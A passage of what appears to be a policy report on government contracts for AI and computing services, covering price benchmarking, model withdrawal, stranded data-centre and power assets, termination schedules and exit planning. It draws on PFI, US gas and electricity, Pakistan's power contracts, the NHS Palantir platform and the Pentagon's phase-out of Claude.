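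The National Audit Office's *Benchmarking and market testing the ongoing services component of PFI projects* (2007) covered the first 11 projects in England to benchmark or market test their services. Prices fell by 19% and 37% in two telecommunications contracts. In seven building projects, most price changes ranged from a 2% cut to a 6% rise, though one school paid 14% more. Three of the seven had reduced their requirements slightly to keep the price down.

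A later Treasury count covered 41 tests on 11 early PFI projects. Public Finance's *Benchmarking more likely to increase fees* (2007) reported that prices rose in 23 of 28 benchmarking exercises and in 7 of 13 market tests. The projects did not choose their method at random, so the gap does not prove that benchmarking itself raises prices. Wages for cleaners and caterers had also been rising faster than inflation. The telecommunications results are more relevant to AI because prices in that market were falling, but they come from only two contracts.

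An advantage of market testing is that a rival must be willing to do the work at the price it quotes. The existing supplier lost six of the 13 market tests, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Sixty-Third Report*. The committee preferred market testing for this reason, except where too few firms would bid. It also found that projects often struggled to find comparable prices for benchmarking.

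Many benchmarking clauses were badly written. The law firm Nabarro reviewed 34 PFI contracts for the National Audit Office and expected only five of the benchmarking clauses to be fully effective and 18 to be ineffective. Some did not explain how to carry out the comparison or which services to compare. Others did not let the public body audit the supplier's figures.

The defence ministry's telephone and data contract with BT had a better process. Every three months, advisers compared prices for a basket of services that made up about 80% of the contract. They found that one network service, costing £40 million a year, was 30 to 40% more expensive than expected. BT initially refused to lower the price, and the negotiation took two years. The ministry eventually saved £15 million a year, but it also accepted a higher minimum volume and received extra services, so the 37% cut overstates what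 price comparison alone achieved.

Benchmarking that takes two years is far too slow for AI. The building projects that completed benchmarking took 9 to 25 months to do it. If the market price falls 30% a year, a benchmark that takes 25 months to apply would set a price more than twice the market's. One court project still hadn't finished benchmarking after 37 months. Under its contract, the first benchmark could only lower the price, so the supplier had little reason to hurry.

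An AI contract can avoid such delays by stating what happens if the two sides do not agree. For example, the ministry could start a comparison with at least three named rivals every six months, with a deadline of 60 days. If the sides still disagreed, the ministry would pay the average of the rivals' prices until an expert decided, or could leave without paying compensation. The supplier would then lose by delaying. This kind of benchmarking suits services that several firms sell in similar form, such as document summarisation, but works much less well for a system built only for the ministry, because nobody else sells one.

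### The price other customers pay

Under a most-favoured-customer clause, the supplier must give the ministry any lower price that it gives a similar customer. The ministry needs access to the supplier's other prices, usually through an annual certificate and a right to audit. Such clauses have long helped contracts adjust to the market. Hubbard and Weiner's *Efficient Contracting and Market Power* (1990) studies their use in US natural gas contracts of the 1950s, where they protected sellers by requiring the pipeline company to match any higher price it paid to others.

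A supplier can weaken the clause by defining similar customers so narrowly that none exist. It can also give other buyers discounts in forms the clause does not cover, such as free credits or free help from engineers. In 2011 the software company Oracle paid $199.5 million to settle allegations that it had not told the US government's central purchasing agency about larger discounts it gave commercial customers. A purchasing office needs auditors, and sometimes a whistleblower, to discover such practices.

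A supplier that must pass every discount on to the government may also stop offering discounts to anyone. The clause protects the ministry only against paying more than the supplier's other customers, so if the supplier is slow to cut its prices generally, the ministry will overpay too. The clause suits AI services sold from a standard price list, as an addition to an index or a benchmark.

### Paying for results and sharing savings

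The ministry could pay only for summaries that pass its test. At signing, 85% pass, so a price of 5.88 for each one that passes gives the supplier the same 100 million a year. If the supplier installs a better model and 95% pass, its income rises to 112 million, so it has a reason to upgrade without being told to.

Payment by result needs a measure that the supplier cannot influence. Caseworkers could mark a random sample each month, since marking all 20 million summaries would cost more than writing them. A supplier might still concentrate on short, easy documents, or write summaries that satisfy the marking criteria but leave out something important. The ministry can reduce these problems by sampling difficult documents more heavily and changing some criteria each year.

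Even if the ministry paid for results, it would still need to index the price to the market, since 5.88 could become far too much for a good summary. Paying for results works best where the supplier controls the outcome. It works badly for goals such as reducing unemployment, which depends on far more than an AI system, and a supplier would charge heavily for accepting that risk.

With shared savings, the supplier shows its costs to the ministry and both sides split any reduction. Suppose the supplier charges 100 million a year at signing and its annual costs later fall from 80 million to 40 million. With an equal split, the price falls to 80 million and the supplier's annual profit rises from 20 million to 40 million. If rivals would do the work for 50 million by then, the ministry would still be overpaying by 30 million.

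When a contract shares savings between the ministry and the supplier, the supplier can exaggerate its original costs or charge the ministry for overheads that belong to other customers. The ministry needs accountants who can inspect the supplier's books, and they will find it hard to work out one customer's share of the cost of a model that serves millions. Informal sharing can work on a small scale. Victoria Dock Primary School had no clause for testing prices, but its contractor, Atkins, agreed to share its savings and provided extra services such as new playground areas. For a ministry, shared savings suit a system that has no market equivalent, such as software written to connect its own databases.

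### Replacing chips

Lower prices do not ensure that the ministry gets better technology. A contract for chips should specify when the supplier will replace them and how well the new ones must perform. The Met Office's agreement with Microsoft includes an upgrade after five years, but an AI buyer may need one sooner or may prefer to keep older chips that still meet its needs.

The upgrade requirement should specify how much work the site must do, because a supplier could meet a requirement for "the latest generation" with the slowest chip in a new range. The ministry could require the site to process a set of the ministry's own tasks at least three times as fast for the same payment and no more electricity. It should also fix the upgrade date, because a supplier that replaces the chips a year before the contract ends gives the ministry only one year of benefit.

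The supplier will include the cost of a scheduled replacement in the original price. If nobody can predict what new chips will cost in five years, the ministry may do better with a right to order a replacement at a price it can benchmark then. The decision should also depend on the length of the contract, since a ministry whose chip contract lasts only three to five years can get new chips by buying again.

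### When the supplier changes or withdraws a model

AI developers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones to free chips for the new ones. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Business customers who connect to models through software usually get notice, and Anthropic promised at least 60 days in its published 2025 policy.

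Two months' notice may be too short for a government. Suppose the ministry needs five months to test a replacement and renew its security approval. It would then go three months without an approved model, and 5 million documents would pile up. The contract should therefore require at least as much notice as the ministry's approval process takes, and the ministry should time that process in a trial before signing.

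The ministry needs the right to accept or refuse a new model. An upgrade clause could give it access, within 30 days of release, to any model the supplier offers to commercial customers. But a model that does better on public benchmarks may do worse on the ministry's forms, or may phrase its summaries so differently that other software can no longer read them. The supplier should run the old and new models side by side until the new one passes the caseworkers' test, and pay for any retests.

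The price should stay per document throughout the change. If the ministry paid per token, a replacement that used twice as many tokens could double the bill even if the token price stayed the same. The replacement should count as the same service under the price clause, so the supplier cannot use a new product name to restart the formula at a higher price.

To keep an old model running, the supplier must reserve chips for a model that few others use, and may reasonably charge for that. The ministry may be left with a system whose security flaws attackers have had more time to find. A right to keep the old model for up to a year, at a price agreed in advance, gives the ministry time to move without obliging the supplier to run the old model indefinitely. If no replacement passes the test by then, the ministry should be able to leave without a termination payment, because the supplier is no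 longer providing the service it sold.

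## Deciding who pays for assets that lose their use

A price clause stops the ministry from overpaying for what it uses, but it does not settle who bears the loss when the ministry stops using a site, a power plant or a set of chips before the owner has recovered its cost. The two sides can most easily agree on how to divide that loss before either has spent anything.

### How AI agreements strand assets

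Demand can fall short of the forecast. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity faced new risk after the US midterm elections. Much planned capacity never gets built, so the likely loss is far smaller.

Better technology can also leave capacity idle while demand grows. Suppose the ministry rents 1,000 chips for 50 million a year to run its own models. If a new model needs a tenth of the chip time per document and the number of documents doubles, the ministry needs only 200 chips but still pays 40 million a year for the other 800. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) quotes a similar warning about power plants, that advances in hardware and software could reduce data centres' electricity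 use.

Chips can become obsolete while they still work. A chip is worthless once its electricity and floor space cost more than buying the same work from newer chips. The H100 had not reached that point by late 2026.

When a data centre closes, its owner can move the chips but not the power lines. *The state of large load rate design*, by CoBank, a US bank that lends to rural utilities, cites a McKinsey forecast of nearly $7 trillion in data-centre investment by 2030, about 65% of it in servers and storage. American power companies had the same problem with equipment that served paper mills, car plants and textile factories that closed between the 1970s and 1990s. Households and small businesses often ended up paying for it.

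### Clauses that allocate the loss

| Clause | What it requires | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay | The buyer pays for a minimum quantity, used or not | The buyer orders cautiously, but may later use things it doesn't need because they cost nothing extra |
| Minimum demand charge | The buyer pays for a set share of the capacity it reserved | The buyer reserves only what it expects to use |
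| Collateral | The buyer provides a deposit, bank guarantee or parent-company guarantee | Speculative buyers drop out, and so may sound buyers with little cash |
| Exit fee | The buyer pays a fixed sum to leave | The buyer leaves only if that saves more than the fee, which becomes too high near the end of the term |
| Declining termination payment | The buyer pays the cost the supplier has not yet recovered | The supplier is willing to build, but has a reason to overstate its costs |
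| Buy-back | The supplier takes equipment back at a price set in advance | The supplier chooses equipment that will keep its value |
| Right to resell | The buyer can pass unused capacity to someone else | The buyer looks for another user |

The effect of these clauses depends on who keeps the income from a replacement customer. If the ministry pays a fixed 30 million for capacity it gives up and the supplier keeps whatever it earns from reselling it, the supplier will look hard for a good price. If the ministry instead guarantees the full 100 million and receives the resale income, the supplier has no reason to look for a good price. A right to resell solves this by letting the ministry find the new customer itself, but the supplier may reasonably want to approve that customer's security and credit.

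### How high a take-or-pay rate should be

Scott Masten and Keith Crocker worked out the best rate in 1985, in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, a study of natural gas. They argued that the payment should equal the seller's loss when the buyer does not take delivery:

take-or-pay rate = (contract price − price the seller can get elsewhere) / contract price

Suppose the ministry has reserved computing at 100 a unit, and the supplier could sell the same unit to someone else for 70. The best charge for refusing a unit is 30% of the price. If a unit is worth only 60 to the ministry one month, the ministry would lose 40 by taking it and 30 by refusing it, so it refuses. The supplier collects 30 from the ministry and 70 from the other customer.

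At a rate of 80%, refusing a unit would cost the ministry 80, so it would use a unit worth only 60 to it even if another customer would pay 70. At 10%, it would refuse a unit worth 85 to it, and the supplier would have to sell that unit to the other customer for 70. In both cases the unit goes to the customer who values it less, which wastes money whichever side bears the loss.

The formula gives a rate near zero for a standard AI service, because the supplier can sell the capacity to other customers. It gives close to 100% of the rent for a building that nobody else wants. The best rate for chips changes with the market. In a shortage, the supplier can rent them to someone else for more than the contract rent and loses nothing, but in a surplus it may lose most of the rent. The ministry could therefore agree to pay the difference between its contract rent and a published rental index for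 any chips it gives up, and nothing when the index is higher.

When a pipeline buyer refuses gas, the producer can leave it in the ground and sell it later, but a computing supplier cannot sell chip time that has already gone unused. A computing supplier without a second customer therefore loses more per unit than a gas producer would.

A ministry that compares bids only by unit price invites the same distortion that federal price limits caused in the gas market. A supplier can win by pairing a low unit price with a high minimum purchase, so the ministry should compare the total bill under each bid at the lowest use it thinks possible.

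### A termination schedule for the ministry's site

The firm that spends 200 million on the ministry's site needs 20.4 million a year for twenty years to earn 8%. If the ministry leaves with *m* years to go, the cost the firm has not recovered, in millions, is:

20.4 × (1 − 1.08⁻ᵐ) / 0.08

The firm loses less if it can find another tenant. Suppose again that the next best tenant would pay 12 million a year. The termination payment should then be the unrecovered cost minus the present value of that tenant's rent.

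| Ministry leaves after | Unrecovered cost | Value of another tenant's rent | Termination payment | All remaining rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 200 | 118 | 82 | 407 |
| 5 years | 174 | 103 | 72 | 306 |
| 10 years | 137 | 81 | 56 | 204 |
| 15 years | 81 | 48 | 33 | 102 |
| 20 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*All figures in millions, rounded.*

The unrecovered cost falls slowly because most of the early rent goes towards the firm's return. Halfway through the contract, the firm still has about two-thirds of its money to recover. A schedule that fell by an equal 10 million a year would leave the firm 37 million short after ten years if it had no other tenant, so the firm would raise the rent to cover that risk.

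The last column shows the cost of leaving under a carelessly written clause that makes a departing ministry pay all the remaining rent at once. Leaving after five years would cost 306 million, which is 132 million more than the firm needs to recover its investment with an 8% return, and the firm would still have the site.

The two sides will disagree about what another tenant would pay. If the firm says the site will be worth only 50 million to anyone else after five years, the termination payment rises from 72 million to 124 million. The ministry can protect itself with an option to buy the site for its unrecovered cost of 174 million and look for a tenant itself. The firm then has less to gain from a low estimate.

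The schedule should apply when the ministry leaves by choice. If the ministry leaves because the power or cooling keeps failing, the firm should get no more than the site's value to someone else, which is 103 million after five years. Otherwise the firm would recover its full investment however badly it ran the site.

Chips need a repayment schedule separate from the site's. Suppose a set of chips costs 100 million and the supplier recovers that over five years at 8% interest, or 25 million a year. If the ministry stops using the chips after two years, 65 million is still unpaid. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, the supplier can sell them for 49 million, and the ministry owes the remaining 16 million. If the same chips were on the site's twenty-year schedule, 87 million would still be unpaid after five years, when the chips would be worth 17 million.

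### Gas pipelines in the 1980s

American gas pipeline companies made their largest commitments when gas was scarce. *Lenape Resources* (1997), a legal note in the Energy Law Journal, describes how they signed risky long-term take-or-pay contracts, often at high prices, to secure supplies for their customers. Demand and market prices then fell in the early 1980s.

By the end of 1985, producers and pipelines had settled claims for $3.5 billion. Buyers still faced an estimated $6.5 billion in take-or-pay liabilities, including $1.4 billion in litigation or arbitration, and forecasters expected another $7.2 billion in 1986. Columbia Gas Transmission, one of the largest pipeline companies, went bankrupt in 1991 after it could not get out of its expensive gas contracts.

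In 1984 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate trade in gas and electricity, made the losses worse by removing most of the minimum payments that local gas companies owed to pipelines. The local companies could then buy less, but the pipelines' obligations to producers stayed the same. A ministry that reserves computing for several public bodies would face the same problem if those bodies could leave freely, so it should ask each one to commit to part of the minimum payment.

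The liabilities also delayed reform. *Take-or-pay provisions in natural gas contracts* reports that FERC regarded them as a major obstacle to competition. From 1987, FERC let pipelines charge customers for part of their settlement costs if the pipelines absorbed a share, so households that had never signed a contract paid some of the loss.

AI prices have no ceilings like those on gas, but buyers who reserved chips at high prices in 2026 could face similar losses if a surplus follows.

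### Opening US electricity to competition

In 1996 FERC's Order 888 required electricity companies to open their power lines to competitors. Wholesale customers, such as town-owned utilities, could then buy cheaper power elsewhere, which would leave their old suppliers with plants built to serve them. FERC calculated what a departing customer owed with this formula:

stranded cost = (expected annual revenue − market value of the released power) × years the customer would have stayed

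If a customer had been paying 20 million a year, the released power was estimated to sell for 12 million a year, and the supplier could reasonably have expected the customer to stay for ten more years, the customer owed 8 million a year for ten years, or 80 million. If the power would actually sell for 16 million a year, the supplier's loss was only 40 million. A customer that thought the estimate of market value was too low could try to sell the power on its own.

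A group of smaller utilities argued that the formula could pay suppliers more than they had lost, because it covered any gap between the old cost-based rates and later prices. Maloney, McCormick and McGowan (1996), in *Stranded Cost Recovery*, also objected to the formula, arguing that an asset's value depends on its cash flow, not on lost revenue.

The rule also limited recovery to costs that were "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Recovery of stranded costs by public utilities and transmitting utilities*, 2012). For wholesale contracts signed after July 1994, a supplier could recover stranded costs only if the contract provided for it. FERC reasoned that anyone signing after that date could see competition coming. The same reasoning applies to AI agreements signed today, since both sides know that the technology may make the assets redundant.

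According to *Order 888, Between the Lines* in Public Utilities Fortnightly, FERC warned that the wholesale stranded costs covered by the order might be small beside those from competition to supply households and businesses. FERC left most of these larger costs to the states. Most estimates in the mid-1990s put the national total above $100 billion. Many states let power companies recover these costs through extra charges on customers' bills. After 2000, natural gas became more expensive and some nuclear plants that had seemed stranded became profitable again. A ministry that makes a large termination payment should therefore ask for a share of the gain if the site later earns much more than the schedule assumed.

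### Pakistan's unused power plants

Pakistan's government guaranteed payment for far more power plant capacity than people use. Private companies built the plants under long contracts that required a state agency to pay for available capacity, whether or not the plants ran. Demand grew more slowly than expected, and many customers turned to their own solar panels.

Capacity payments made up 61% of the cost of electricity in Pakistan in the year to June 2025, while thermal plants ran at 42.5% of their capacity, according to the regulator's figures in Profit's *61% of Pakistan's Rs2.94 trillion power bill in FY25* (2026). Consumers paid an average of 14.3 rupees per kilowatt-hour for capacity and 9 rupees for energy. When customers leave the grid, those who remain share the same capacity payments, so their bills rise and more of them have a reason to leave.

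The government tried to renegotiate these contracts in 1998, 2012, 2020 and 2024, according to IEEFA (2024), an energy research institute. In the latest round it ended five contracts early and sought to move 18 other producers to take-and-pay, under which the state pays only for the electricity it receives. SDPI's *Revisiting private power agreements* describes the final terms as a less strict hybrid that ties payments to generation but still reimburses plants for their actual fixed maintenance costs.

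The government claimed savings of 411 billion rupees from the first five terminations (Dawn, *Renegotiation of IPP contracts*, 2024). By March 2025 it put lifetime savings from all the revised agreements at 1.3 trillion rupees (Bhutta, *Savings from IPP deal revisions top Rs1.3 trillion*, 2025). That is less than nine months of capacity payments, which came to 1.807 trillion rupees in the year to June 2025. Nukta reported that these payments had fallen only 4.9% from the year before, although many of the new terms applied for only part of the later year.

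The government expected revised terms at four state-owned plants to save a further 1.57 trillion rupees, partly through lower returns and less protection against a falling rupee (Dawn's *Govt expects to save Rs1.57tr by revising terms*). Because the state owns these plants, part of that saving is money it would have paid itself.

Some private producers said they had ended their contracts under duress. According to The Express Tribune, the power secretary told a parliamentary committee that several producers had broken their contracts and could either comply or face a financial audit. Even if the government was right, investors in Pakistan's next power plants may ask for higher returns to cover the risk of a fifth renegotiation.

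An AI agreement could create the same burden if a government guaranteed payment for a national computing centre sized for an optimistic demand forecast. The government could limit its exposure by guaranteeing payment for only the first stage and making each later stage depend on how much capacity users buy.

### Power tariffs for data centres

US power companies have recently written many of these clauses into their tariffs, the published prices and terms for each class of customer. The best-documented example is AEP Ohio's tariff, which the state's utility regulator approved in July 2025 to protect other customers from paying for equipment that data centres might not use (PUCO, 2025).

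The law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff* sets out the terms for new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts:

- The customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity it contracts for, whether or not it uses it. The previous minimum was 65%.
- The contract lasts at least eight years after a build-up period of up to four years.
- A customer without a strong credit rating and ample cash must provide collateral.
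- A customer that cancels or delays its project by more than a year repays all the construction costs.
- A customer can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to someone else.
- A customer can leave from the end of the fifth year after the build-up if it pays three years of minimum charges.

In a contract of minimum length, the right to leave is worth little. The customer can first leave three years before the end, when the exit fee equals all the minimum charges it still owes. Leaving early saves money only in longer contracts.

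The tariff greatly reduced the queue. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 megawatts, about three times its recent peak demand across all customers. They requested formal studies for 13,023 megawatts and signed contracts for 5,642, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, replied that the 30,000 figure had always been speculative, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

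Both sides may be right. If most of the requests were speculative, the tariff worked as intended by revealing how many developers would risk their own money. But the figures don't count the sound projects that moved to another state. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, so more than two-thirds of its contracted data-centre demand predates the stricter terms.

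Other states have adopted similar clauses. Of the 77 US tariff filings that CoBank examined, 44 required extra collateral and 33 set a numerical minimum bill, which averaged about 80% of contracted capacity. Dominion, a Virginia power company, requires $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. Customers with good credit can avoid up to 70% of that. Michigan's regulator set collateral at half the exit fee and lets it decline over the contract. The potential loss also shrinks over that time, so this matches it more closely than a fixed sum does.

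A government can be on either side of such a tariff. If it rents a data centre, the operator will pass on the minimum charges. If it builds a public power line for a private data centre, it can use the same clauses to protect taxpayers. The Army's land leases avoid much of this problem because the developers finance the projects themselves. A landlord still needs collateral to cover the cost of removing abandoned buildings, however.

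### Contracts shorter than the plants they pay for

Gas plants can run for 30 years or more, but few customers will sign for that long. The longest minimum term in CoBank's survey was 20 years, and Pennsylvania's regulator has proposed a five-year minimum in a model tariff (NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*). NV Energy's tariff in Nevada is an exception. It ties the agreement's length to the useful life of the clean power plant the customer pays for, and it charges fees for leaving early. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026) describes the tariff as voluntary and for existing customers.

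The gap matters most for plants built for one customer. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulator approved three gas plants, totalling 2,262 megawatts and costing $3.2 billion, mainly to supply a Meta data centre. The power company, Entergy, has a 15-year contract with the customer. According to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), consultants for the regulator's staff said that minimum bills would cover the full cost of the plants, but the fee for leaving within the 15 years would not cover the project's full cost.

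Entergy spreads the plants' cost over 30 years. If Meta's minimum bills cover only each year's share, about half the cost ($1.6 billion) will still be unpaid when the 15-year contract ends. An Entergy executive said that if Meta did not renew, other customers would have "a gift paid for by Meta" (BIZ Magazine). That would be true if the bills repaid the whole cost in 15 years, or if the plants were then worth more than the remaining debt, but not if the region had more power than it needed. The contract terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true.

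Two months later Meta changed how it financed the data centre. An investment fund took 80% of the project through a new company, and Meta now rents the building under four-year leases that it can decline to renew. Meta has promised to cover the investors' losses if it leaves.

Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, argued on behalf of two groups opposed to the plants that the arrangement left electricity customers less protected than the investors. The company that signed the power contract no longer belonged to Meta, so Meta's guarantee of its payments might not be enforceable. Miller did not establish that the guarantee had failed, but asked the regulator to demand a legal opinion. A ministry can avoid this uncertainty with a clause that keeps the original guarantor liable after any sale until the ministry accepts a replacement.

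WBRZ's *State regulators weigh in on Entergy, Meta deal* reported in March 2026 that Meta and Entergy had since proposed four more gas plants under a 20-year deal, five years longer than the first. The longer term narrows the gap between the contract and the plants' life, but leaves about ten years of a 30-year plant's life uncovered.

When a customer will not sign a contract for the life of the plant, the supplier can recover the cost faster. On the ministry's 200 million site, a ten-year contract at 29.8 million a year would leave no unrecovered cost to dispute at the end. The supplier could also choose assets that other customers will want, such as a plant with a strong connection to the wider grid.

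### What a US agency can promise

American law makes it hard for a federal agency to offer the long guarantees in these tariffs. Most federal contracts contain a termination-for-convenience clause, which lets the agency end the contract whenever that is in the government's interest. The supplier can recover the cost of the work it has done and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit it expected from the rest. It also has no claim to any remaining option years, because the agency never promised to use them.

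Congress usually provides operating money one year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not yet provided. An agency therefore generally cannot promise fifteen years of take-or-pay charges. Multiyear contracts partly avoid this limit. They set a cancellation ceiling, the most the supplier can receive if Congress stops the funding. The ceiling falls each year as the supplier recovers its initial costs, much like the ministry's termination schedule, but usually over no more than five years. Federal contracts for utility services can generally run for ten years, which is long enough for the shortest AEP Ohio contract but not for a 15- or 20-year one.

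If a government cannot promise to pay when it leaves a contract early, the supplier will charge more to cover that risk. Suppose the firm building the ministry's site thinks there is a 5% chance each year that the ministry will leave without paying anything, and expects no other tenant. To earn 8% on average, the firm needs 29.6 million a year instead of 20.4 million, and the ministry pays the extra 9.2 million every year even if it stays for the full term.

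If the ministry and the firm agree on the 5% risk, the higher rent and a full termination schedule cost the same on average. But the ministry usually knows more about its own plans than the firm does. If it thinks the chance of leaving is only 1%, it expects to save money by accepting the termination payments and keeping the lower rent.

An agency that cannot bind later budgets can still reduce the firm's risk by paying part of the construction cost at the start. If it paid 100 million of the 200 million from one year's budget, the firm's unrecovered cost and the rent would both halve, and the agency would owe or lose much less if it left. About 40% of the tariffs in CoBank's survey require customers to pay for studies or grid upgrades in advance for the same reason. The agency bears the loss on whatever it pays for, so it should pay for the parts that will be easiest to reuse, such as the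 grid connection.

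## Making sure the government can leave

A termination schedule sets what the ministry owes when it leaves, but the ministry cannot stop using a service that people depend on until a replacement works. The right to leave is therefore of little use unless that replacement can be ready in time.

### Counting back from the end date

A break clause is a right to end a contract on a set date before its full term. The ministry usually has to give notice a few months ahead, and officials may treat the notice date as the time to decide. By then, a ministry that plans to leave should already be moving to its new supplier.

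Suppose the ministry wants to replace the supplier of its document service. Officials write the requirements, invite bids and choose a winner, and the security team approves the new system. Engineers then move the records and rebuild the connections to the ministry's databases. The two systems run side by side until the caseworkers are satisfied, and the old supplier helps throughout. The table gives assumed times for an open tender and for a quick competition between suppliers the ministry has already approved.

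| Step | Open tender | Approved rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | 2 | 1 |
| Run the competition | 8 | 2 |
| Obtain security approval | 5 | 0 |
| Move records and rebuild connections | 3 | 3 |
| Run both systems | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |
| Latest start in a three-year contract | Month 16 | Month 28 |
| Latest start in a two-year contract | Month 4 | Month 16 |

*All figures in months.*

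A ministry that uses an open tender has to start replacing its supplier four months into a two-year contract, before it knows whether the service is any good. The short contracts that suit AI services therefore work best if the ministry keeps at least one rival supplier approved.

The old supplier can also make up for lost time if the contract obliges it to keep the service running after the end date:

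latest start = end date + months of guaranteed service afterwards − months needed to replace the supplier

Twelve months of guaranteed service would move the latest start in the two-year contract from month 4 to month 16.

### The NHS data platform

England's National Health Service (NHS) recently faced this problem in public. Its Federated Data Platform connects information that hospitals keep in different systems, so that staff can, for example, schedule operations without searching several databases. NHS England, which runs the service, awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each participating hospital trust and regional health board has its own version of the platform. The contract can fund up to 240 organisations.

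NHS England committed to only three years, from March 2024 to March 2027. It could then extend the contract by two years and twice more by one year, for a maximum of seven years. In its award notice, NHS England (2023) valued the contract at £182 million and forecast that it could reach £330 million, but it committed to neither sum because it pays for what it uses.

NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) ends after the initial term unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants to extend. However, officials and the press called March 2027 the break clause. According to Powell, NHS England's chief data officer told MPs in June 2026 that it would have to inform Palantir by December if it was not extending. The contract's actual default suits a buyer because missing the deadline ends the contract instead of renewing it, but accidentally leaving a system that hospitals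 use every day could also do harm.

NHS England can also end the contract at any other time for its own convenience, but must then make a termination payment. If it lets the term expire, it owes only unpaid charges and any payments for assets it takes over, so March 2027 was the cheapest time to leave.

Ministers did not take the opportunity. A government review had found that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run to 2029. He described the extension as temporary. The government will start a formal tender in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in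 2029, not now*.

If a tender takes 18 months, it had to start by September 2025 to finish by March 2027, and that leaves no time to move any hospital to the new system. In June 2023, NHS England signed a 12-month, £24.9 million contract to move important products from Palantir's earlier platform, built up during the Covid-19 pandemic, to whichever supplier won the contract for the new one (NHS England, 2023). If the next move also takes a year, the tender had to start by September 2024, six months after the contract for the new platform began.

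The government's 18 months may be cautious. The original tender took just over ten months from the first notice to signature. At that speed, a new one could have started as late as May 2026 and still produced a signed contract by March 2027, but with no time left to migrate. In April 2026, a minister wrote in answer to a parliamentary question that a decision on the extension was still due that year (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026).

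### What the contract lets the NHS do

Foxglove, a legal campaign group that opposes Palantir's role in the NHS, disputed the claim that four months was too short. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) argued that nobody had to replace Palantir by March 2027, because the contract obliges the company to provide support for up to 24 months after it ends.

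The contract supports the main part of this argument. Palantir must provide "termination services" for the period that NHS England specifies in a notice. These include the work in an exit plan and any other services the notice requires. This wording is broad enough to cover running the platform as well as advising a new supplier. The exit schedule stays in force after the contract expires. The main clauses and definitions do not set a maximum period, and Hegarty takes the 24-month figure from section 5 of the exit schedule.

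On that figure, support would have lasted until March 2029. A tender that started in December 2026 and took 18 months would have ended in June 2028, leaving nine months to move. If moving takes a full year, the tender would have had to start by September 2026. The campaigners' plan was therefore possible only if the government had started the tender at once, and even then the schedule was tight.

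The government's own plan has the same weakness. If its tender starts in July 2027, it will finish in January 2029, about two months before the extended term ends, and if it starts in December 2027, it will finish three months after the term ends. Neither date leaves time to move up to 240 organisations. NHS England will probably need either a further extension or the termination services that campaigners wanted it to use in 2027. The current extension leaves those services unused, so they could keep the platform running into 2031 if the 24-month figure is right.

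NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists other safeguards against lock-in:

- NHS organisations can export their data at any time.
- The platform does not replace hospitals' patient record systems.
- NHS staff build and maintain many of the products that run on it.
- Other suppliers can develop applications for it.
- NHS England owns the material it commissions, including a common way of organising the data.

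These safeguards protect the data better than the applications. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software underneath the platform, and the contract describes the platform's applications as functions built on Foundry. A new supplier could take the data and the designs but would probably have to rebuild the applications to run on other software. Staff skilled at building on Foundry would also need retraining.

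The contract also makes Palantir responsible for writing and updating the exit plan. The supplier knows its system best, but it has the most to lose if the plan works. A buyer in this position should ask a rival to carry out part of the plan as a trial, well before the contract ends.

The two extra years may make leaving harder. Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs about how the company would use that time to improve its position for future contracts, according to *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026). Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but its final report is due in 2029, when the tender should be finished or nearly finished. An interim report in 2027 would be more useful to the people writing the requirements.

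### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In early March 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself and its contractors six months to phase out Anthropic's products, including Claude, whereas the NHS had years to prepare its exit.

Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude there, described replacing the model itself as simple. The rest of the switch takes much longer, because engineers must disconnect each integration separately and a new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified system. Staff also have to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model makes. Lauren Kahn, a former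 Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that they would trust the replacement too much at first.

The same applied to Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of its workflows and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times that cited two people familiar with the matter. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If his unofficial estimate is right, a replacement that entered certification on the day of the order would have been approved six to twelve months after the deadline.

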